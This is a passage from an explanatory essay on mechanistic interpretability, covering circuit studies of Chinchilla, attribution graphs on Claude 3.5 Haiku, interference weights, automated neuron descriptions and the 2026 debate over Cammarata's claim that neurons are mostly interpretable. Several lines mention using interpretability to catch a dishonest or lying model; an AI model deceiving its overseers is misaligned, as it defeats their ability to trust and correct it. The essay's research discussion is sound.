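When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 components together, the model recovered most of its normal accuracy, measured against the second question's answer. When they patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions mattered much less than those contributions suggested, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. One head in layer 24 mattered much more than its direct contribution suggested. They found that it collects information from the text of the right answer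 and moves it to the final token, where later heads use it.

The most interesting of these, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the final token to the letter beside the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads spread their attention over all four letters, or nearly always attend to the same letter whatever the answer is. So Chinchilla's good performance came from a mixture of a general method and some cruder ones.

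### Changing the answer labels

After finding the heads, Lieberum and colleagues turned to the harder task of explaining what information the heads use, well enough to predict what would happen on different inputs.

An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. For the correct letter heads, three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' effect on ordinary questions. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries clustered toward the corner for the correct letter. This suggested that each corner might represent a position in the list.

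To test the guess, they changed the questions but kept the three dimensions they had found using A to D.

| Change to the questions | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Different separators between answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three dimensions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

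The guess was therefore about half right, because the heads use both general information about position in a list and information specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote short pseudocode for the heads but warned that its variable names were only approximately correct, and that the inaccuracies would probably matter for odd inputs such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

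The study clearly showed that circuit-finding tools can run on large models, which refuted the strongest version of the claim that circuits wouldn't scale. Its coverage is much less encouraging, because the researchers traced only the last steps of one narrow skill, on six topics chosen because Chinchilla did well on them. They didn't examine how the model determined the correct answers. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, which they hoped others would automate.

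### Building a readable stand-in

Anthropic's method automates much of that work and builds circuits from features instead of whole heads and layers. Sparse autoencoders find features, but they don't show how the features at one layer produce those at the next, because the MLP layer in between is full of polysemantic neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. These features can then take the place of the layer's neurons.

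They used a cross-layer version. A feature in it takes its input from a single layer of the residual stream but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where each $W^{k \to \ell}$ is a learned matrix. This is a partial answer to a problem that Templeton and colleagues had not known how to solve, which is that large models spread a feature over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. That's easier to read, but if the original model really does build up the concept step by step, it's also wrong.

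Getting from there to a diagram of one answer takes several more steps.

1. Replace every MLP layer in the model with the transcoder's prediction, and leave the attention layers alone. This is the replacement model.
2. Choose one prompt. At every layer and token, calculate the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction, and add it back as an error term. Also freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers.
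3. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output. Draw an edge wherever one node directly affects another.
4. Delete the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes by about 10 times and the explained behaviour by about 20%.
5. Read the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The result is an attribution graph. Its edges are easy to calculate because step 2 removes every nonlinear interaction between features except their activation thresholds. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ times a weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature gets input from a "Dallas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, from a "state" feature with strength 2 and weight 0.3,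 and from an error term that contributes 0.4. The total is 3.0, with two-thirds from the Dallas feature and 13% from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

After step 2, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, because a correction term makes up any difference between them. This match doesn't show that the two reach the output in the same way, so researchers have to test each graph on the original model.

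### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. A model might also identify Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this.

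The attribution graph contained both a path through "Texas" and a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". Along the path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the longer path by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it produce words that weren't capitals. In the best test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

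The swap probably wouldn't have worked if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. However, the result depends on setting features to unusual strengths, and some other swaps needed even stronger settings, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

When Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise and settle the rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They then inserted a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, either because the transcoder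 had missed the relevant features or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

These examples go well beyond the Chinchilla study. The researchers did not have to guess in advance which components mattered, and they recovered intermediate steps that never appear in the model's output. Asking Haiku to explain itself would not have been a substitute for this analysis. When it adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

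### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model did.

The replacement model also matched the original only loosely. Without error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found easy. That model's transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Haiku transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, so Haiku's replacement probably matched its original less closely.

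Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs predict what happens when someone alters the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a decent rank correlation, 0.72, with the effect of actually removing the first feature. They also applied the same change to the stand-in and the original and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

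Larger dictionaries made the discrepancies slightly worse in direction and considerably worse in size. This is perhaps the most awkward result for anyone who hopes that scale will fix the method, because bigger transcoders reconstruct activations better without becoming more faithful to how the model works.

Human labelling is another source of error. Addition is unusually easy to study, because researchers can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for "the sum ends in 5". They wondered how much worse their labels must be for the many shades of refusal. Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that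 was active on all 12.

Lindsey and colleagues said there was a "very significant likelihood" that the method, when used for safety work, would miss the computation that mattered. They thought that finding nothing wrong with a model was only a very modest reason to believe it was safe. The sceptics and the people who built the method therefore agreed about how reliable it was in 2025.

### Why the model looked there

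The biggest omission from the graphs is how the model computes its attention patterns. Because step 2 freezes those patterns, the graphs show what information moves from one token to another but not why.

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had known this since 2021. The attribution graph for Haiku leaves out this central step and shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that this made "Sally" more likely. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that this could be seen as a regression.

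The method fails in the same way on multiple choice, the task from the Chinchilla study. The Anthropic team asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the token after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. In Chinchilla, that information lies in the queries and keys of the correct letter heads, which the 2025 method holds fixed. In separate experiments, the team found three features in Haiku that seem to mark the correct option, but much of its account of how the model uses them was conjecture.

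Attention can in principle be included. A head's attention score is a product of a query and a key, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. But with an average of 235 active features per token in Haiku, one head comparing two tokens could involve about 55,000 pairs. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out a method of this kind in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and built it into attribution graphs. That fills the gap in principle, but Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still described the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They offered their own method, which looks for a few interpretable dimensions in the space where queries and keys interact.

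Circuit tracing has also spread to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone draw attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it had experimented with while assessing the model's alignment. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small commercial model, Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the prediction that circuit tracing would never run on a frontier model.

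### Weights that do nothing

Each attribution graph covers one prompt. To learn what a model might do on prompts nobody has tried, researchers would want a description of its circuits that holds for every input, like the source code of a program. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they had turned to single-prompt graphs mainly because a model's weights stay hard to read even when researchers have good features, which makes such a description hard to produce.

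A virtual weight is the overlap between the direction one feature writes into the residual stream and the direction a later feature reads from it. It's the same for every prompt. A small model might have 4,096 features and 4,096 tokens sharing a residual stream of 256 dimensions. As in the pentagon, nearly every pair overlaps a little, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight when it does nothing useful or makes the model worse.

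In August 2026 the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* traced interference weights in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers wrote out all of the model's roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs.

They looked at how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. After the token "IN", the next token should be "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because other paths through the network outweigh this one.

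To sort useful weights from interference, they scored each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, and it is negative for weights that do harm. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, $p$ is the model's probabilities for the next token, and the average runs over a large sample of text. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token. The formula gives 0.42 if that token has a probability of 0.3, but only 0.0002, about 2,000 times less, if it has a probability of 0.0001. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can therefore be large and barely matter. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions"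 dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second.

The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and many of the rest were dispensable. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. By the power law that relates loss to compute, the 0.07 increase is equivalent to losing about a third of the model's effective compute, though the law may not hold for a model this small.

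Fifteen percent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights. The researchers estimated that they could keep 90% of the total helpfulness with 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, but that is more weights than the original model had. They suspect that a better score would not help much, and that progress depends on finding different units in which the same computation needs fewer connections. Their measures also take too much computation to apply throughout a frontier model.

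This is the best evidence so far for the pessimistic forecast about circuits, if the forecast is about whole models rather than single answers. The forecast is still unresolved, since better units may exist. But in 2019 Olah hoped for readable code perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, and a one-layer model with a 4,096-token vocabulary already takes up about that much space.

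## The 2023 forecast that language models would explain every neuron

Researchers developed dictionaries and transcoders because many had decided that neurons were the wrong thing to interpret. In May 2023, five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, a team at OpenAI was still interpreting neurons, using GPT-4. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) released a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the InceptionV1 circuits with Olah, had the original idea. By late 2026 he was the best-known advocate of the view that results like these had made networks look much messier than they are.

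### How GPT-4 described a neuron

The procedure was essentially the one researchers later used to check dictionary entries. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and used the 20 that most activated a neuron to get a short description of it from GPT-4, such as "days of the week". Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, used the description to guess the neuron's activation on every token of some test text. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

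If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the guess, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Take the "days of the week" neuron and the sentence "Class is on Wednesday every week". Suppose that the true activations on the six words are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and that the simulator guesses 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The top of the fraction comes to 60 and the bottom to about 68, so the score is 0.88. Guessing 10 instead of 8 costs very little, because a correlation ignores the overall scale. Missing "week" altogether costs more, but the description still passes the 0.8 mark that OpenAI used for a well-explained neuron.

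The test text mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Neurons fire so rarely that a purely random sample would contain few firings to predict.

Correlation was a cheap substitute for a better test, which Bills and colleagues called ablation scoring. For that test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses while the model ran, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. They compared this distance with the one that results from holding the neuron at its average:

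$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

If the guesses change the predictions by 0.003 and the average changes them by 0.010, the score is 0.7. A description scores 0 if it helps no more than knowing the neuron's average. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked this measure reasonably well.

### A few good descriptions and many bad ones

In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average was 0.147 in layer 10, which the team used for comparisons. The scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of variance accounted for. A description with the layer 10 average accounted for about 2% of the variance in its neuron's behaviour, compared with 64% for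 one scoring 0.8.

Scores got worse in deeper layers. They also plummeted, in Atkinson and Feucht's word, as the subject model got larger, and using a larger explainer model improved them only slowly. Even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

The team also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. It started with a random direction in the activations, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's guesses, and repeated. The resulting directions in layer 10 scored an average of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. The high scores are less surprising because the procedure tunes each direction to be easy to describe, but the result fit the growing belief that neurons were the wrong units to study.

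### What OpenAI expected

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, co-wrote the paper, which was part of the company's plan to have AI systems do that research. In its announcement, OpenAI called the approach promising because "it scales with the pace of AI development", and predicted that "we will find better explanations" as models became more intelligent. It wanted to eventually interpret its largest models this way, to detect safety problems before and after release, but admitted that it had a long way to go before such methods could reveal dishonesty.

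The forecast gave no date or threshold. It also depended on which of two trends the team had measured was stronger, because explanations improved as the explainer model grew and worsened as the subject model grew. A laboratory that uses its newest model to interpret that same model makes both larger together, and in the 2023 measurements the growth of the subject had the greater effect.

OpenAI had some reason for optimism. Explanation scores rose when GPT-4 revised its description of a neuron after proposing counterexamples to it. They also rose when the team trained subject models with a different activation function, which suggested that some of the difficulty came from the architecture. Cammarata later made much the same argument about image models.

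The announcement acknowledged several limits of these descriptions. A neuron that fires on full stops might help predict a capital letter or help count sentences, and the description "full stops" would not show which. Some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for. A description also records only a correlation between the neuron's activity and the text, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unusual text.

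### What a high score missed

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (September 2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test the description "days of the week", for example, they had a language model write sentences containing matching words, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it.

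The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" but missed "Thursday" in one test sentence, and also fired on part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new one, so it did not help distinguish better descriptions from worse ones.

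A bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five strongly activating excerpts, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The rest of the time, the mistake doesn't affect the score, even though half of what the description covers is wrong.

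Their other test, a causal one, swapped activations between prompts, much as the Chinchilla study did. If some neurons represent the year, putting their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by GPT-4's scores, the swap worked about as often as with randomly chosen neurons on most tasks. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did far better, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So the neurons carried usable information, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which ones did. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

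They also thought English was a poor language for explanations. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and such wording can be vague. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella or all Italian food. Readers could ask a human writer what the phrase meant, but they have no useful way to do that with 300,000 automatically generated descriptions.

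Transluce, an interpretability lab, continued with the method anyway. Its researchers fine-tuned language models to write the descriptions and simulate the neurons, where OpenAI had only prompted GPT-4. But even a better-written description can miss what a neuron does if it covers only what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's output, both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, and someone reading the activating texts would see a mix of religion and hacking.

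### Cammarata's change of mind

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. In it he argues that the field misread its founding examples and that most neurons can be understood as they are.

One of those examples was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. In 2020, Olah's team, which included Cammarata, looked for a property that cats and cars share and decided there wasn't one. Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. The neuron would then have one meaning, which looks like two when people label images by the objects in them. Anyone with the model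 can test this by checking whether the neuron also responds to a V that isn't part of a cat or a car.

The other example was the circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread over several dog neurons, which the team had taken as evidence of superposition. Storing the signal that way is useful only if later neurons recover it from the combination, and Cammarata now says that nothing in the network does. He adds that the team showed only one such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

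He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable before, and 99% to 100% were easy to interpret afterward. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network short of neurons should instead save space by combining unrelated things in the same neuron. The result also goes against Olah's 2019 theory that mid-sized networks are confusing because they lack capacity.

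Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern, then adds offshoots of that pattern, and then offshoots of those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated meanings. In superposition, by contrast, the network could have combined almost any rare features, so one can learn nothing from the combination.

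The weakness of this idea is that a person can connect nearly any two topics through a few plausible steps. An explanation of a mixed neuron is much more credible if researchers watched the offshoots appear in order than if they invented the path afterwards. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Neurons that respond to several features aren't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. If two such features in a two-neuron layer point diagonally, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Finding that neurons respond to fewer features than people thought is therefore only indirect evidence about superposition.

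### Poles, and the 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata counted poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. One, the gate, passes through a function that maps most negative values to nearly zero. The neuron multiplies the result by the other sum, which can have either sign. If the gate is 4, the activation is about 8 when the other sum is 2 and about −8 when it is −2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two poles push the model's output in opposite directions. They can also respond to quite different text.

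His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

He warns that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to steam engines. His tools had also listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but often the neuron was predicting that the next word is "boat", which the tools missed because they used only the preceding text.

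### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

The essay compares the 90% with a figure from 2023, when about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the OpenAI team's most generous measure. That is about 5,200 neurons, more than the number that scored at least 0.8, so the threshold was probably lower. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a fifty-fold increase in one quantity.

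| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | A whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Question | Does GPT-4's short description predict the activations? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Related offshoots | Lower the score unless the description covers them | Allowed |
| Result | About 1.7% | About 90% |

The "do it yourself" neuron can fail the older test but pass the newer one. Suppose it fires equally on "diy" and on the last word of "do it yourself", each appearing once in a 20-token test, and GPT-4 describes it as "the letters iy". The simulator predicts only one of the two firings, so the score is 0.69, below the threshold for a well-explained neuron. The neuron passes by the 2026 standard because it has one main function with an offshoot.

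A low score in 2023 could mean either that the neuron had no clear pattern or that GPT-4 had described it badly, and the test couldn't distinguish the two. Splitting neurons into positive and negative poles also raises the newer figure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two interpretable units. GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative activations, so they gain little from the split. A fair comparison would run the same test on both models. Until someone does that, the two figures support the claim that the field underrated neurons but don't show by how much.

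### Three tests on a Qwen model

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November with measurements that are easier to interpret. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few small groups of neurons, called experts, and the other experts stay idle. They named three ways neurons could have turned out hopeless to interpret. The neurons might have had no identifiable role in the computation, fired on too many kinds of text for a short description, or had descriptions too vague to predict when they fire.

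To find out which activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2% to zero on every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. The effect is larger than it sounds, for the reason Bushnaq gave about dictionaries. By the rough power law between loss and compute, a 2.9% higher loss leaves about 56% of the effective compute, since $1.029^{-20}$ is roughly 0.56. That is still far better than the 10% left by the GPT-4 dictionary, and this test altered far more of the network than one layer. But the test measures sparsity, not understanding, because the remaining 7.8% of activations kept their exact values and were not replaced with anything derived from an explanation.

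Tigges and colleagues next sorted each neuron's activity by its circuits, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. A Colorado neuron, for instance, had a rare mode for tornadoes. This partly answers OpenAI's worry about full stops, since two neurons that fire on the same text can affect later neurons differently. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

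They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which did well on several tests:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage done by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired, where the neuron was strongly active.
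- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is probably the most impressive, because it goes from the description to the neuron, the direction in which GPT-4's descriptions had done badly in 2023. But the test was weaker than the one Huang and colleagues ran, because finding some matching text that excites a neuron doesn't show that all matching text does.

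The 95% figure depends heavily on the comparison with random text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where it fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so about 2% of its flags would be right. This error rate is invented, and real ones may well be lower. Near misses, like "2001" for a neuron that fires on "2000", are also much harder to judge than random text.

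The 73% is a share of the repairable damage. If only 80% of the damage were repairable, for example, the simulation would restore 58% of the total. The figure also covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues observe that descriptions predict stronger activations better.

### Objections, and who made them

By 20 October, before the measurements appeared, researchers outside Goodfire had replied sharply to the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind the 2023 audit of GPT-4's descriptions, called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting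 but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

Potts's complaint was fair when he made it, because the essay's 90% comes from audits that Cammarata calls preliminary. The November tests partly address it. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, since knowing what most parts respond to is a small fraction of knowing how they work together. How small is a matter of opinion, and I don't know of any agreed unit for measuring 0.01% of a model's workings.

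Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and five of its employees wrote the companion paper. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want replications by people with no stake in the company.

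Shone and Dunlap don't quite meet that condition, because they worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. They studied what neurons in open models add to the output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to follow a computation through the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That matches Geiger's expectation about dictionaries and probes.

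The sparsity result has held up less well. inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire had left one group of neurons untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

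inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
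| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there. The same group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

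testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, objects to the choice of text. Researchers wanted interpretability in the first place because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, whereas descriptions come from the text that somebody happened to test. A neuron with one tidy job on ordinary web pages might do something else during a long task that nobody tried. OpenAI had given much the same warning in 2023, and nothing in the newer tests removes it.

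### Whether describing every neuron would explain the model

Cost is no longer an obstacle to describing every neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million dictionary features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so describing them all at the same price per unit would cost a little over $1,100. At 20 words each, the descriptions would total about 27 million words, or some 300 long books. Nobody would read them all, but an auditor looking for something specific would only need to search them.

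Searching for a concept is different from explaining an answer. At one description per second, reading about the 286,000 neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days. The reader would then know what the model had detected, but not which of those things led to the answer. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata, Olah and others (2020), had correctly stated the requirement that every neuron be meaningful and that the connections between neurons form meaningful circuits.

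Explaining how neurons connect is harder than explaining each neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually means changing many neurons, though most of them are related to the fact. That relevance makes the model easier to interpret, but a reader still has to combine many descriptions to learn one thing. Transluce reported in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model, so the problem may be tractable for individual answers. A catalogue of neurons would also leave out attention heads.

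Descriptions of single neurons may not capture everything a model represents. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes an attempt to move a simulated car smoothly from one position to another by changing a model's activations in a straight line. Along the way the output became nonsensical, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. Even a single quantity such as position may follow a curved path through the activations of many neurons, each of which might look easy to interpret on its own.

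So a complete set of accurate descriptions would be a very useful parts list, but it wouldn't explain the model. OpenAI's 2023 prediction that better models would write better descriptions has come true, although no one has scored the old and new descriptions with the same test. Its hope of interpreting the largest models well enough to catch dishonesty had no date and remains unresolved. The common belief after 2023 that neurons were too tangled to be worth reading now looks wrong, or at least much too strong.

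Researchers could determine how much of a model the descriptions capture by replacing every neuron's activation, in every layer at once, with the value a simulator predicts from the neuron's description, and measuring the effective compute that remains. The published simulations compensate for removing individual neurons, but errors that are harmless one at a time may compound when they all occur together. Errors did compound in Anthropic's replacement models, even though those models read the true activations instead of English sentences.

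## The sceptics' forecast that interpretability would find no practical use

A partial account of a network could still be useful if it let engineers do something they couldn't do otherwise. From 2023 onwards, several AI safety researchers doubted that it would. They mostly accepted that networks contain real structure and that people could find some of it, but they expected a simpler method to work at least as well for any practical job, such as catching a harmful request or a lying model.

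### Segerie on deception

Segerie (2023) made the broadest version of this forecast in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda had listed 20 ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. Whenever someone wants to do something with interpretability, he wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it". He was referring only to large models such as GPT, and he said he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong.

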